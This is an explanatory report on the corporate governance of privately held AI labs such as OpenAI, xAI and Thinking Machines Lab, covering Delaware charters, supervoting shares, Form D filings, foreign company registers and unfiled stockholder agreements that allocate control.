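# What outsiders can learn about the internal governance of privately held AI labs

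## What a private lab may keep to itself, and what it means to hold authority

A privately held AI lab is an AI developer whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange and that does not file regular public reports with a securities regulator. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the best known. Even if hundreds of millions of people use its products, such a company does not have to tell the public who owns it, how the owners vote or what they have agreed among themselves. Anyone who wants to know whether the chief executive could release a model against the board's wishes, or whether an investor could stop it, has to work from state filings, leaked terms, policy documents and testimony. Understanding these sources requires some knowledge of company law.

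### How a company is governed

Broadly, stockholders elect directors, directors appoint officers such as the chief executive, and officers run the work. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's *General Corporation Law* supplies their default rules. Under that law, the board manages the business or directs those who do. The bylaws or the board determine how officers are chosen and how long they serve. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any or all directors without giving a reason.

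A company can change nearly all of this, and whether outsiders can see the change depends largely on which document it appears in. The company files its charter, also called the certificate or articles of incorporation, with the state, and anyone may request a copy. It keeps the bylaws, which set internal procedures and rank below the charter, in its own files, along with the board's resolutions.

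Those unfiled documents can shift quite a lot of power in ways that someone with only the charter would not see. On a board of nine, five directors make a quorum by default, and three of those five can carry a vote. The Delaware Code allows bylaws to lower the quorum to a third of the board, unless the charter forbids it, and then three directors can meet and two can decide. A board may also hand most of its powers to a committee, which may consist of a single director.

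Other changes, such as dividing stock into classes with different voting rights, have to be in the charter. Supervoting shares carry more votes each than ordinary shares, so a founder can hold a majority of the votes with a minority of the stock. Suppose a founder owns 20 of every 100 shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder then casts 200 of 280 votes, or 71%. At ten votes a share, the founder needs only slightly more than one-eleventh of the stock, about 9.1%, for a majority.

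A charter can also let one class of stock elect particular directors. Where it does, the Delaware Code lets only that class remove them without cause, so an investor who bought most of the remaining stock could not do so. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors, gets its power from a special class of stock of this kind. A third device is to give a director more than one vote. If a charter gives one director more votes than all the others combined, that director can decide any board vote alone. Press reports have attributed such a provision to Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati.

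Several labs are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside stockholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* quotes Anthropic's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This status determines what directors must weigh, but not who picks them. OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit foundation picks the directors, so Axios' judgment that the status matters more than the foundation seems doubtful. The status is also hard to enforce. In a private Delaware company, only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing duty. The company must report to stockholders on its public purpose every two years, but has no general duty to publish the report.

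### What a listing would bring into the open

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The main part of the statement is the prospectus. The company then files annual, quarterly and event-driven reports for as long as the shares trade. Regulation S-K, which contains the SEC's rules on what most of these documents must include, covers control of the company in some detail.

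| Subject | What a listed US company must publish | What a private one must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Large holders | Every known holder of more than 5% of a voting class, plus the holdings of directors and top officers | Nothing |
| Voting rights | A description of each registered class of stock, with the charter and bylaws attached | The charter, through the state |
| Directors and officers | Names, careers and any arrangement with another person behind a director's selection; most changes within four business days | No regular list, though a Form D, the short notice of a private share sale, names them |
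| Material contracts | Copies of important contracts outside the ordinary course of business, sometimes with terms blacked out | Nothing |
| Related-party dealings | Most transactions above $120,000 in which directors, executive officers, large holders or their close relatives have a material interest | Nothing |

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now owns the AI lab xAI. The cover page of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that each Class B share carries ten votes to Class A's one, that Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves, and that Musk will control the outcome of matters that need shareholder approval. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share of the votes at 85.1%. A reporter might spend months trying to establish the same facts about a private lab and end up with an approximation.

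A lab can raise billions of dollars and remain private, because the duty to register with the SEC depends on the number of shareholders as well as assets. A company with more than $10 million in assets must register once a class of its shares is held by 2,000 people, or by 500 who are not accredited investors (roughly, wealthy or professional ones). Most employees paid in stock are not counted, and a fund that pools many backers' money generally counts as one holder.

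A stock market listing doesn't answer every question either, because the SEC wrote its rules for people deciding whether to buy stock. Companies must disclose who elects the board and who has contracts with whom. But no item in Regulation S-K requires them to say who approves a training run, or who can halt the release of a model that has failed a safety test. A company might describe such things if it thinks investors would care.

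### Which labs are private in December 2026

Anthropic stopped being a privately held lab this year. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Its prospectus is now public, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT on November 19. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, the company raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, more than any company before it.

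xAI has no listing of its own. It bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in turn, effective February 2, 2026, before going public itself in June. Outsiders therefore get the parent's disclosures. These cover who controls SpaceX, and they need not cover how decisions run inside the AI business. Google DeepMind has been in much the same position for years as a part of Alphabet.

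OpenAI is still private but has begun the process of listing. On June 8, it announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had submitted a draft registration statement, writing, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." It added that it had not settled on timing and that some of its plans would likely be easier to carry out as a private company. The filer is OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). Only the SEC's staff can read a confidential draft, so the public cannot yet see a draft of the document that would answer many of the questions outsiders ask about OpenAI. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that an issuer must publicly file the S-1, along with every earlier draft, at least 15 days before the road show, the meetings where it pitches the shares to investors.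 That may be a long way off, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview on September 11 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

Three other prominent labs remain private and have been raising money privately. Coverage of the latest round at one of them, Thinking Machines Lab, shows how uncertain the facts about such a company can be. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* cited one person with knowledge of the talks, who said the lab would raise at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. By September 6 the reported figure was $5 billion to $6 billion, with the chipmaker Nvidia supplying about half, according to further reporting by The Information relayed by Dina (2026) in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. The later figure is consistent with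 "at least $1 billion", but a reader who took $1 billion for the size of the round would have been off by a factor of five or six and would have missed the biggest investor.

Safe Superintelligence, run by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $7 billion by late August, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reported that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake a month earlier, when the lab still had no product. Mistral, a French company subject to French company law rather than Delaware's, announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money. Samsung led that round, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led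 round* (2026). Private companies like to announce prices and lead investors, but their announcements rarely mention voting or veto rights.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

Suppose a lab's chief executive holds back a finished model for another month of safety tests. The board thinks this is a mistake and can dismiss the chief executive. A stockholder with most of the votes sides with the chief executive and can replace the board. Who has authority over the release?

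The chief executive, the board and the stockholder all have some formal authority, meaning the legal right to make a decision or to appoint and remove those who make it. The chief executive can delay a model's release today. The board can overrule the delay directly, since the law puts the management of the company under its direction, or it can find a chief executive who will release the model. The stockholder ordinarily cannot order a release or a delay and can only change the people who do, by installing new directors. That takes time, so this right is of little use against an imminent release.

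Practical authority is the ability to settle a decision, whoever holds the legal right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the classic treatment by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), calls this "real authority." In their model, a superior has the right to choose among projects and a subordinate can recommend one. Each tries to learn what the projects are worth, and the superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, the superior picks the project they like best. Otherwise, the superior does better to accept an informed subordinate's recommendation than to pick blindly, because some of the projects are disastrous and the two parties' interests overlap at least in part. The subordinate therefore settles the matter with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

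If a part-time board has *E* = 0.2 and a full-time executive has *e* = 0.9, the executive has practical authority 72% of the time and the board 20%. In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough to act. The charter would read the same if the board were far better informed and those shares were reversed. Aghion and Tirole also found that subordinates put less work into finding things out when they expect a superior to step in. They argued that overloaded superiors and urgent decisions, both common in AI labs, shift real authority to subordinates. The labs' staff run the safety tests, write up the results and know the launch date, and directors mostly learn what the staff bring to them.

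Practical authority has sources besides information, and the model leaves out some that probably matter more at a lab. Key researchers can threaten to leave. A supplier can have power over a company without holding any votes. If Nvidia does provide half of Thinking Machines Lab's new money, the lab will depend on one firm for cash and, very likely, for chips. Outsiders can't easily know how much that would matter in a dispute.

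Four questions help assess any claim that somebody "controls" a lab: which decision is meant, who may make it, who can remove or overrule that person, and what date the claim applies to. If the claim is that Musk controls xAI, the answers are firm for the election of directors at its parent company, SpaceX. Musk chooses them, and no other stockholder can outvote him while he keeps his majority. This depends on the date, because SpaceX was describing a charter that would take effect only when the share sale closed, and before February 2026 xAI was a separate company with its own charter and stockholders. For the release of a particular xAI model, the voting figures show that Musk could ultimately get his way, but not who normally approves the release.

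Altman's remarks in September are harder to interpret. By Ma's account, he told his interviewer that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so that it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", and that the company had discussed pausing as its models reached new levels of capability. He may have meant a decision about the timing of the listing or about a pause in development. Under the default rule, either decision belongs to the board, whose members OpenAI's foundation can replace. Altman announced the first and talked freely about the second, which is some evidence that he held practical authority as of September 11, 2026, but not that he could have done either over the directors' objection.

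## What incorporation and fundraising filings must show

The charter is the first document to consult when checking a claim about who controls a lab. It is better evidence than interviews with insiders on a few questions, but it doesn't help with others, especially who owns the company.

### Inside a Delaware charter

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation* lists the few things every charter must contain. The company must give its name, its registered office and agent in the state, its purpose, and the name of the incorporator, who signs the first papers. The purpose can be as broad as any lawful activity. A company with more than one class of stock must also give the number of shares in each class and each class's powers, preferences and rights.

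Most of what a charter can reveal about control is in those class rights. Under the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, so a charter that doesn't mention voting rights creates no supervoting shares. But a charter can let the board set the terms of new stock by resolution, as *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* allows. The company files that resolution separately, in a certificate of designations, so someone who orders only the charter may miss it.

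A public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its statement of purpose, under the rule reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Delaware § 362*. Outsiders can therefore look up whether a Delaware lab has this status instead of relying on the lab's word.

A company can choose to put much more in its charter, such as a requirement that a supermajority of stockholders or directors approve particular decisions. It can even transfer powers from the board to other people, because the Delaware Code makes the board's authority subject to the charter. A lab could use its charter, which anyone can read, to give an outside safety panel the final decision on releases, though an unfiled contract might achieve nearly the same result.

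The charter's main omission is ownership. It gives the maximum number of shares the company may issue, but not the number it has issued or the names of the holders. A reader could learn that Class B shares carry ten votes each without learning whether the founder holds all of them or none. The charter usually omits the directors' names too. It has to name the first directors only if the incorporator's powers end when the company files it, and it doesn't have to name their successors.

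Sometimes the charter points to a document that outsiders can't see. Delaware allows most charter provisions to depend on facts outside the charter, as long as the charter makes clear how those facts operate. The charter of Bumble, the dating-app company, gave "Principal Stockholders" ten votes a share and everyone else one, and defined Principal Stockholders as the parties to a separate stockholders agreement. After a stockholder sued, Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery upheld the arrangement in 2023. Outsiders knew that only the founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, and the investment firm Blackstone qualified, because Bumble, a listed company, had disclosed the agreement. If a private lab used the same wording, a reader of its charter would learn that some holders had ten votes a share but not who they were.

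### Ordering a copy

According to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Frequently Asked Questions*, a free search on the division's website returns a company's file number, formation date and registered agent. For $20, the division provides more detail, including the company's filing history. At the rates in *Subchapter XVIII. Miscellaneous Provisions*, a plain copy of a document costs $10 for the first page and $2 for each further page, so a 40-page charter costs $88. A certified copy, which a litigant might want, costs $130. The division doesn't have companies' bylaws, so outsiders can't get them there.

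The order form in the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Instructions for properly completing a Certification Memo* has boxes for "All Charter Documents" and "Restated forward". A restated charter combines the original and its amendments in one document, and venture-backed companies commonly adopt one at each funding round. "Restated forward" appears to cover the latest restatement and whatever the company has filed since. It costs less than ordering all the charter documents and is enough to learn the charter's current rules.

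A company's current charter may not show how its rules have changed, because each restatement replaces the old wording and need not mark the changes. Earlier versions can fill that gap. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charters back to 2021 and posted them online. Willison (2026) noticed from them that the company's stated benefit was once the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" and only later became humanity's long-term benefit. Older charters also show when a power was in force. If a class of stock gained the right to elect directors in one restatement and lost it in the next, a claim that its holders had that right is true only for the period between the two filings.

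The Division of Corporations sells copies one document at a time. The statute doesn't require it to supply bulk data or databases, even under the state's freedom of information law. Outsiders therefore can't download every lab's charter and monitor them automatically for changes. They have to order new copies each time they want to check.

A Delaware corporation's annual report is a better source on its directors than its charter. Private companies do not have to publish a regular list of their directors, but the Delaware Code's *Corporation Franchise Tax* chapter requires each corporation to send the state a report by March 1 every year with the names and addresses of all its directors on the filing date. A director or officer who knowingly makes a false statement in the report commits perjury. Apart from certain tax information, the report is open to inspection, and the order form has a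 space for the years wanted. The company need not name its shareholders or all of its officers in the report, as the Delaware Division of Corporations has pointed out in a warning about misleading solicitations. Because the report covers only directors serving on the filing date, a director who joined in April and resigned the following January might never appear in one.

### Directors with more than one vote

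Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code sets the rules for weighted director votes. Suppose a lab has five directors, four with one vote each and a founder with five. Where the statute refers to a majority of the directors, it then means a majority of the votes, both for a quorum and for a decision, so the founder, with five of the nine votes, could hold a valid meeting alone. The extra votes also apply on committees unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. The other directors keep one small protection, which is that the board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, so any of the four could make the founder call a meeting.

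*Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* (2015) arose because a company had left its chairman's extra vote out of its charter, where it belonged. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, two manufacturers, Semperit and Sri Trang, owned a Delaware joint venture in the latex glove business and chose four directors each. Their 1998 agreement and the company's bylaws gave the chairman, who always came from Semperit's side, a casting vote to break most ties. In January 2015 the board split evenly over a royalty of 1.75% of net sales, the chairman broke the tie, and a Sri Trang director sued the next day.

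Vice Chancellor Laster reasoned that a tie-breaking vote is a form of unequal voting power, which the statute requires a company to put in its charter. A bylaw is not enough, even if everyone agreed to it. He found a "colorable claim" that the casting vote was void, and that the royalty decision was therefore void too. The ruling came early in a suit that the plaintiff wanted to speed up, so it carries less weight than a final judgment, and LexPlug's flat statement that such a bylaw is void goes a little further than the ruling. But the wording of section 141(d) leaves little room for a different answer. After the suit began, Semperit's directors proposed adding the casting vote to the charter, apparently because they saw the risk.

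Most claims about power inside a private lab rest on somebody's word, but an outsider can check a reported weighted director vote at a Delaware corporation for about $100. The report is right if the clause is in the charter. If a complete and current set of filings doesn't contain it, either the report is wrong or the company is relying on a vote that a court would probably not uphold. A vote with no legal force can go on settling decisions until somebody objects. The gloves company's chairman, for example, had already used the casting vote in October 2014. The charter is therefore good evidence of formal authority on this point, but weaker evidence of practical authority.

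Vetoes may belong in the charter for the same reason. The law firm Mintz, in *CAUTION*, notes that venture investors often sign agreements under which the company can't take certain steps unless the investors' own directors approve. These include hiring or firing executives, taking on debt, entering a new line of business and selling important technology. Because this gives those directors a power the others lack, Mintz argues that it too may count as unequal voting and may be unenforceable unless the charter provides for it. Mintz cites no court decision on this and is advising clients to be careful, not reporting settled law. Still, the advice has affected the paperwork, and in February 2018 the National Venture Capital Association, whose model documents many startups use, added language to its model charter to cover these approvals.

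A lab that followed the model would have left some evidence of an investor veto in a public document. But the model language refers to a list of decisions in the investors' agreement, so a reader could learn that investor directors have a veto without learning whether it covers anything that bears on safety.

### xAI's change of status

xAI was a Nevada company. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business portal, records that X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023, and had filed two documents by mid-April, its articles of incorporation and an "initial list". The list gave more information about who was in charge than a Delaware charter would have. It apparently named Musk as the only director and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, as secretary, according to press coverage relayed by TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #X.AI*.

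Later that year The Information, citing a filing from late November, reported that xAI had organized itself as a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to the public benefit corporation. The Decoder quoted xAI's stated aim as a "material positive impact on society and the environment" and reported that the status also required xAI to have an outsider assess its performance every year and to publish a report. Delaware's requirements for its public benefit corporations are less strict.

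By May 2024 xAI had dropped its status as a public benefit corporation, without any announcement that drew attention. On May 5, 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen this form. That same month, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called xAI "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk" in a filing in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology later retrieved the Nevada filings, and CNBC reported their contents in August 2025. CNBC wrote that even Musk's attorney seemed unaware of the change, as quoted in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

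So the company's actual legal form had been on file in Nevada for about fifteen months while a business magazine and the founder's own lawyer got it wrong. The Information's story was accurate when it came out, but it became outdated, and people who repeated it had no reason to notice. The lawyer's mistake is more instructive, because a court filing from the founder's side looks like a reliable source. But anyone's description of a company's legal form is second-hand, and the source to consult is the company's latest filing with the state.

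Even the corrected story may be wrong about when xAI became a benefit corporation. In a passage quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation*, CNBC's Lora Kolodny wrote that Musk incorporated xAI as one. The printout from April 2023, however, lists ordinary for-profit articles. Nevada's benefit corporations are also for-profit companies, so this isn't conclusive, but together with The Information's November filing it suggests that xAI took on the status more than eight months after its formation. If so, xAI was a benefit corporation for less than half a year and may have had time for at most one of the annual impact reports that CNBC found it never delivered.

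MediaPost also cites CNBC's report that xAI began running dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis data center a month after it gave up the status. A duty to weigh the environment would not have forbidden the turbines, though the timing is suggestive. The change also did not affect who appointed xAI's directors, so someone who missed it would have been wrong about xAI's duties but could still have been right that Musk was in control. The change mattered most as evidence about Musk's consistency, since he was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission.

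### Form D

A private company must also file a public notice, Form D, when it sells shares under certain exemptions from registration, chiefly Rule 506 of the SEC's Regulation D. The SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017) sets the deadline at 15 days after the first sale, which it dates to the day the first investor is irrevocably committed. Anyone can read the form for free on EDGAR, the SEC's online database.

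On Form D, a company reports its legal name, its type and place of organization, the exemption it claims, the kind of security and the date of first sale, as Securities Lawyer 101 explains. It also lists its directors, executive officers and promoters, and reports how much it wants to raise, how much it has sold so far and to how many investors. The form doesn't show voting rights, and it includes an investor's name only if the investor is also a director or officer.

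xAI filed one on December 5, 2023, within about two weeks of its benefit-corporation filing. It was seeking $1 billion and had raised nearly $135 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Startup Seeks to Raise $1 Billion in Equity* (2023), which noted that the document did not name the investors. The form left open whether any of them had received a board seat. Exactly a year later the company filed another, which the SEC's *Form D* (2024) index page lists as a new notice from a Nevada company. xAI had given up its benefit status by then. A reader of the form could not have found that out, because Form D asks whether the filer is a corporation, a partnership or something else and has no box for a benefit corporation.

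The figures also go out of date quickly. A company must correct material mistakes and update the form every year while an offering continues, but it need not amend the form just because it has sold more shares or found more investors. xAI could have sold the remaining $865 million the following week without updating the $135 million it had reported.

A missing Form D is no evidence that a lab hasn't raised money, because many companies can avoid filing one. The filing requirement applies only to companies that use particular exemptions from registration. A company can instead rely on section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, the general exemption for sales that involve no public offering, which requires no Form D. It then loses Rule 506's protection from most state registration requirements. A company that does use Rule 506 and fails to file usually keeps its exemption anyway. The SEC stopped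 making the filing a condition in 1989 and added a separate rule to encourage filing, according to its *Electronic Filing and Revision of Form D* (Federal Register, 2008). Under that rule, a company can lose the use of Regulation D, but only after a court has ordered it to comply.

### Registers in other countries

Some other countries make private companies reveal much more. Britain's Companies House puts a company's articles of association online for free, and these cover much of what an American company would divide between its charter and its bylaws. The register also names the directors, and private companies periodically report who their shareholders are. Since 2016 most British companies have also had to identify their "people with significant control", meaning anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove a majority of the board, or has significant influence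 or control in some other way. The last test is unusual because it covers practical as well as formal authority, but companies largely have to apply it to themselves.

An AI lab can file with Companies House and still reveal little about who makes its decisions. Google DeepMind's long-standing British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, files accounts there, and journalists have used them to follow its spending on staff. But an ownership search shows only that the company belongs to Alphabet, which was already well known, and Google's executives don't file their decisions about DeepMind's models with Companies House.

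Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a flexible type of French company whose articles largely determine how it is run. The articles are public in the national business register, so they can be more informative than a Delaware charter about how the company appoints its managers and what they may do. Shareholders can still put other arrangements in a private pact. France's register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, used to be open to everyone. After the EU's Court of Justice ruled against general public access to such registers in 2022, France restricted its own in 2024 to people who can show a legitimate interest. That may include a journalist who investigates financial crime, but probably not someone who is merely curious about Mistral.

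Unlike American registers, China's online company register shows a limited liability company's shareholders and how much capital each has subscribed. It also lists the legal representative and the main officers. In early 2025, reporters used Chinese corporate records to establish that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI lab DeepSeek, held most of the company through intermediate entities. Each entry covers one company, so a reader has to trace each corporate shareholder in turn. A company's articles, which would contain any special voting rights, are generally not online.

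The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, starting in 2024, who owned at least 25% of them or exercised substantial control. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only certain foreign companies still had to report.

Outsiders lost little by this, because the public never had access to the reports, which went into a confidential database for law enforcement, some other agencies and, in limited circumstances, banks. Most of the biggest labs would not have had to report anyway, because the law exempted companies with more than 20 full-time American employees, an American office and over $5 million in domestic revenue. A lab with no product to sell, as Safe Superintelligence was when Nvidia invested, might well have had to.

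## Agreements that allocate control without being filed

A complete register of a lab's owners would not show what the owners had promised one another or what the company had promised them. Contractual control is power over a company's decisions that comes from such promises. Company law normally makes control depend on the votes attached to stock, but a stockholder agreement makes it "a function of contract instead" (Rauterberg, 2021, *The Separation of Voting and Control*).

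A contractual power belongs to whoever signed the contract, and the parties can usually change it among themselves. They don't have to tell the state, the public or even the company's other stockholders. To change a power written into the charter, the board has to propose an amendment, the stockholders have to approve it and the company has to file it with the state. Charter powers belong to a class of stock or to an office, and they bind every stockholder, including those who voted against them.

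### Which documents can carry it

In a voting agreement, stockholders promise to vote their shares in a certain way, typically for each other's board candidates. Suppose a founder has 30% of the votes and two investors have 15% and 10%. Someone with a full list of owners would see three minority holders. But if all three have agreed to vote for the founder's candidates, the founder picks the board with 55% of the votes. Legislators have removed the conditions that older company statutes set on these agreements, such as public disclosure and a ten-year limit.

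A proxy lets someone else cast a stockholder's votes, and the stockholder can't always withdraw it. Stockholders can also transfer their shares to trustees, who vote them under a trust agreement. The charter may then show what the trust's stock can do but not who can instruct or replace the trustees, which is why Anthropic's long-unpublished trust agreement mattered. If a holding company owns the lab's stock, the holding company's owners may have divided the decisions among themselves in a separate agreement. If the holding company is a Delaware limited liability company, its public certificate has to contain little more than its name and registered agent.

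The company can also grant consent rights, which require it to get someone's approval before it takes certain steps, and sign side letters, which give one investor terms that the main financing documents leave out. Rauterberg reported in *Separating Voting and Control* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) that a substantial minority of the stockholder agreements he found at newly listed companies included vetoes over major decisions, such as a merger, a change in the line of business or the dismissal of the chief executive.

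A document's title also reveals little about whether it allocates control. The medical technology company Masimo had an employment agreement with its founder, Joe Kiani, that entitled him to stock worth about 5% of the company plus $35 million if he lost the chairmanship or if control of the board changed. Removing him for cause required the votes of 75% of the board. In April 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery treated this as a stockholder agreement because of what it did, according to Ervine (2026), in *Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder Agreement*. The board could still replace Kiani as chairman, but the payment made doing so very expensive. Someone investigating who controls a lab might never think to ask about the chief executive's employment contract.

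### How Delaware came to allow vetoes by contract

For a short time, Delaware law seemed to require companies to put the broadest vetoes on file. The investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, the day before its shares started trading in 2014. The agreement required the board to get his written consent for 18 kinds of action and to support his candidates for a majority of its seats even if he no longer had a majority of the votes. A pension fund that owned stock in the bank sued about nine years later. On February 23, 2024, in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) struck down all 18 consent rights and several of the provisions on the board's membership.

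Laster relied on section 141(a) of the *General Corporation Law*, which allows exceptions to the board's authority only in the statute or the charter, and the founder's rights were in neither. The bank objected that every contract limits a board. An exclusive supply deal, for example, stops a company from buying elsewhere, and a loan may restrict dividends. Laster replied that courts can tell a commercial contract from an arrangement for governing the company. This agreement was not part of a commercial deal, ran indefinitely and gave the board no way to end it. He then applied a 1956 test of whether a provision removes directors' duty to use their own judgment "in a very substantial way". He concluded that the 18 consent rights together did so, because the directors could manage the company only as far as Moelis allowed. He did not decide whether a shorter list would have been acceptable,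 and he let Moelis keep the right to propose candidates for a majority of the board.

Moelis could have had most of what he wanted through the charter, or through preferred stock with special voting rights, but either would have required a public filing. After the decision, outsiders could therefore infer that any veto that broad granted by a Delaware company was either on file or unenforceable.

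The software company N-able then argued that its charter incorporated an entire stockholder agreement with two private equity firms, Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo, because the charter made some provisions "subject to" that agreement. On July 25, 2024, Laster rejected the argument in *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* (2024). He reasoned that companies have to file their charters so that anyone can find out what they authorize and prohibit, and that a charter that absorbed a private agreement would defeat that purpose, "particularly for private companies". The parties could also have changed the charter by amending their own contract, without the stockholder vote that the law requires. Bumble's charter had survived because it contained the voting rule itself and used a private agreement only to identify which stockholders the rule favored.

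The Delaware General Assembly had already abandoned the principle behind the N-able decision by the time the court issued it. *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which the governor signed on July 17 and which took effect on August 1, added section 122(18) to the corporation law. Despite section 141(a), a company may now agree with current or prospective stockholders to refrain from specified actions, to get someone's consent before acting, or to ensure that particular people act in a specified way. The change also covers older agreements, except those that were the subject of a lawsuit on or before August 1.

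The person whose consent is required doesn't have to be the stockholder who signs the agreement. The act refers to "one or more persons or bodies", so a lab could apparently promise an investor, without filing anything, that it won't release a model until an outside safety panel approves.

The company must still receive something in return for the rights it grants, and a court won't enforce a term that contradicts the charter or that the charter itself could not lawfully contain. Directors keep their fiduciary duties, and an investor whose rights the company breaches has remedies under the statute only against the company, not individual directors. A company's charter can also bar it from making such contracts. An outsider who finds that clause can rule out an enforceable veto of this kind. If the charter doesn't mention the subject, the company is free to grant one.

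The act also makes a lab's charter a less reliable guide to who holds vetoes. Section 122(18) expressly allows contracts that require particular directors' consent, so a lab now has less reason to follow Mintz's advice and mention such vetoes in its charter. Section 141(d) apparently still requires the charter to include any extra votes for a director, but an investor with a contractual veto may not need them.

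Critics of the act objected to the secrecy and to the shift in power. Before it passed, Laster pointed out in a post that the new agreements "will not be filed with the Secretary of State", as quoted by Shobe, Shobe and Clayton in *Moelis and Private Equity in the Public Market*. Zachary Gubler, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The "Section 122 Revolution" and What to Do About It* that Delaware relies on directors to take their legal duties seriously, and that a stockholder with a veto might not be a director. He would allow such contracts only with directors and controlling stockholders. His point is stronger for a public benefit corporation, because an investor who blocks the directors generally has no duty to weigh the public purpose unless a court decides that the investor controls the company.

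On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the *Moelis* decision because the pension fund had sued too late; the comparable time limit was three years. The court treated the founder's rights as voidable, not void, since the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. A stockholder can challenge a void provision at any time because it never has legal effect. But a voidable provision is "provisionally effective", in Laster's words in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (2026), and a stockholder who waits too long can no longer have it set aside.

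According to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, the justices did not decide whether the vetoes had violated section 141(a), and stockholders can still challenge a particular use of them. The bank had disclosed its agreement when it went public, so the fund could have sued immediately. When the time limit for suing would start for a stockholder in a private lab who had never seen the agreement is less clear. Still, the best starting assumption is now that an unfiled veto at a Delaware lab is binding.

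### The case against "stealth governance"

Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, criticized these contracts in *Stealth Governance* (2022), before any of this litigation. She argued that startups use stockholder agreements to set rules that belong in the charter and bylaws, partly because agreements are easier to change and partly because only the parties can see them. She proposed that investors remain free to contract privately about matters such as how and when they pay for stock, but that courts strike down contracts that replace the governing documents.

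Since private companies don't file their agreements, Fisch couldn't sample them. She relied on the venture capital industry's model forms, a New York City bar committee's summary of typical terms, a small number of court decisions and Rauterberg's data on companies that went public. About 55% of those companies had been under a stockholder agreement before they listed. That figure is good evidence that such agreements are common, but it doesn't show what a particular lab has signed. Shobe and colleagues studied 1,362 companies that went public from 2010 to 2021 and found that vetoes as sweeping as Moelis's were rare. But this finding is a poor guide to how strong private companies' agreements are, because many agreements end when a company lists.

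Fisch objects that these agreements mislead people who read the charter, and may leave even fellow investors unsure who makes the important decisions. She also argues that they prevent companies and courts from learning from each other. Other companies can copy an unusual charter provision and judges can rule on it, but private terms vary and mostly go untested.

Fisch's third concern is accountability, because companies also use these contracts to get stockholders to waive their statutory rights. Daniel Grove, a former employee of the e-cigarette maker Juul, wanted to inspect the company's records for a possible case against its directors. Juul argued that he had waived his right to inspect them, and the Court of Chancery left open whether such a waiver was valid. In 2021, the Delaware Supreme Court let sophisticated stockholders waive their right to have a court value their shares in a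 merger, reasoning that they had given up only their own rights. Fisch replied that if every stockholder has to sign, the right no longer exists for anyone. At an AI lab, employees with stock are among the few people who might have both a legal right to see internal records and a reason to worry about what is in them.

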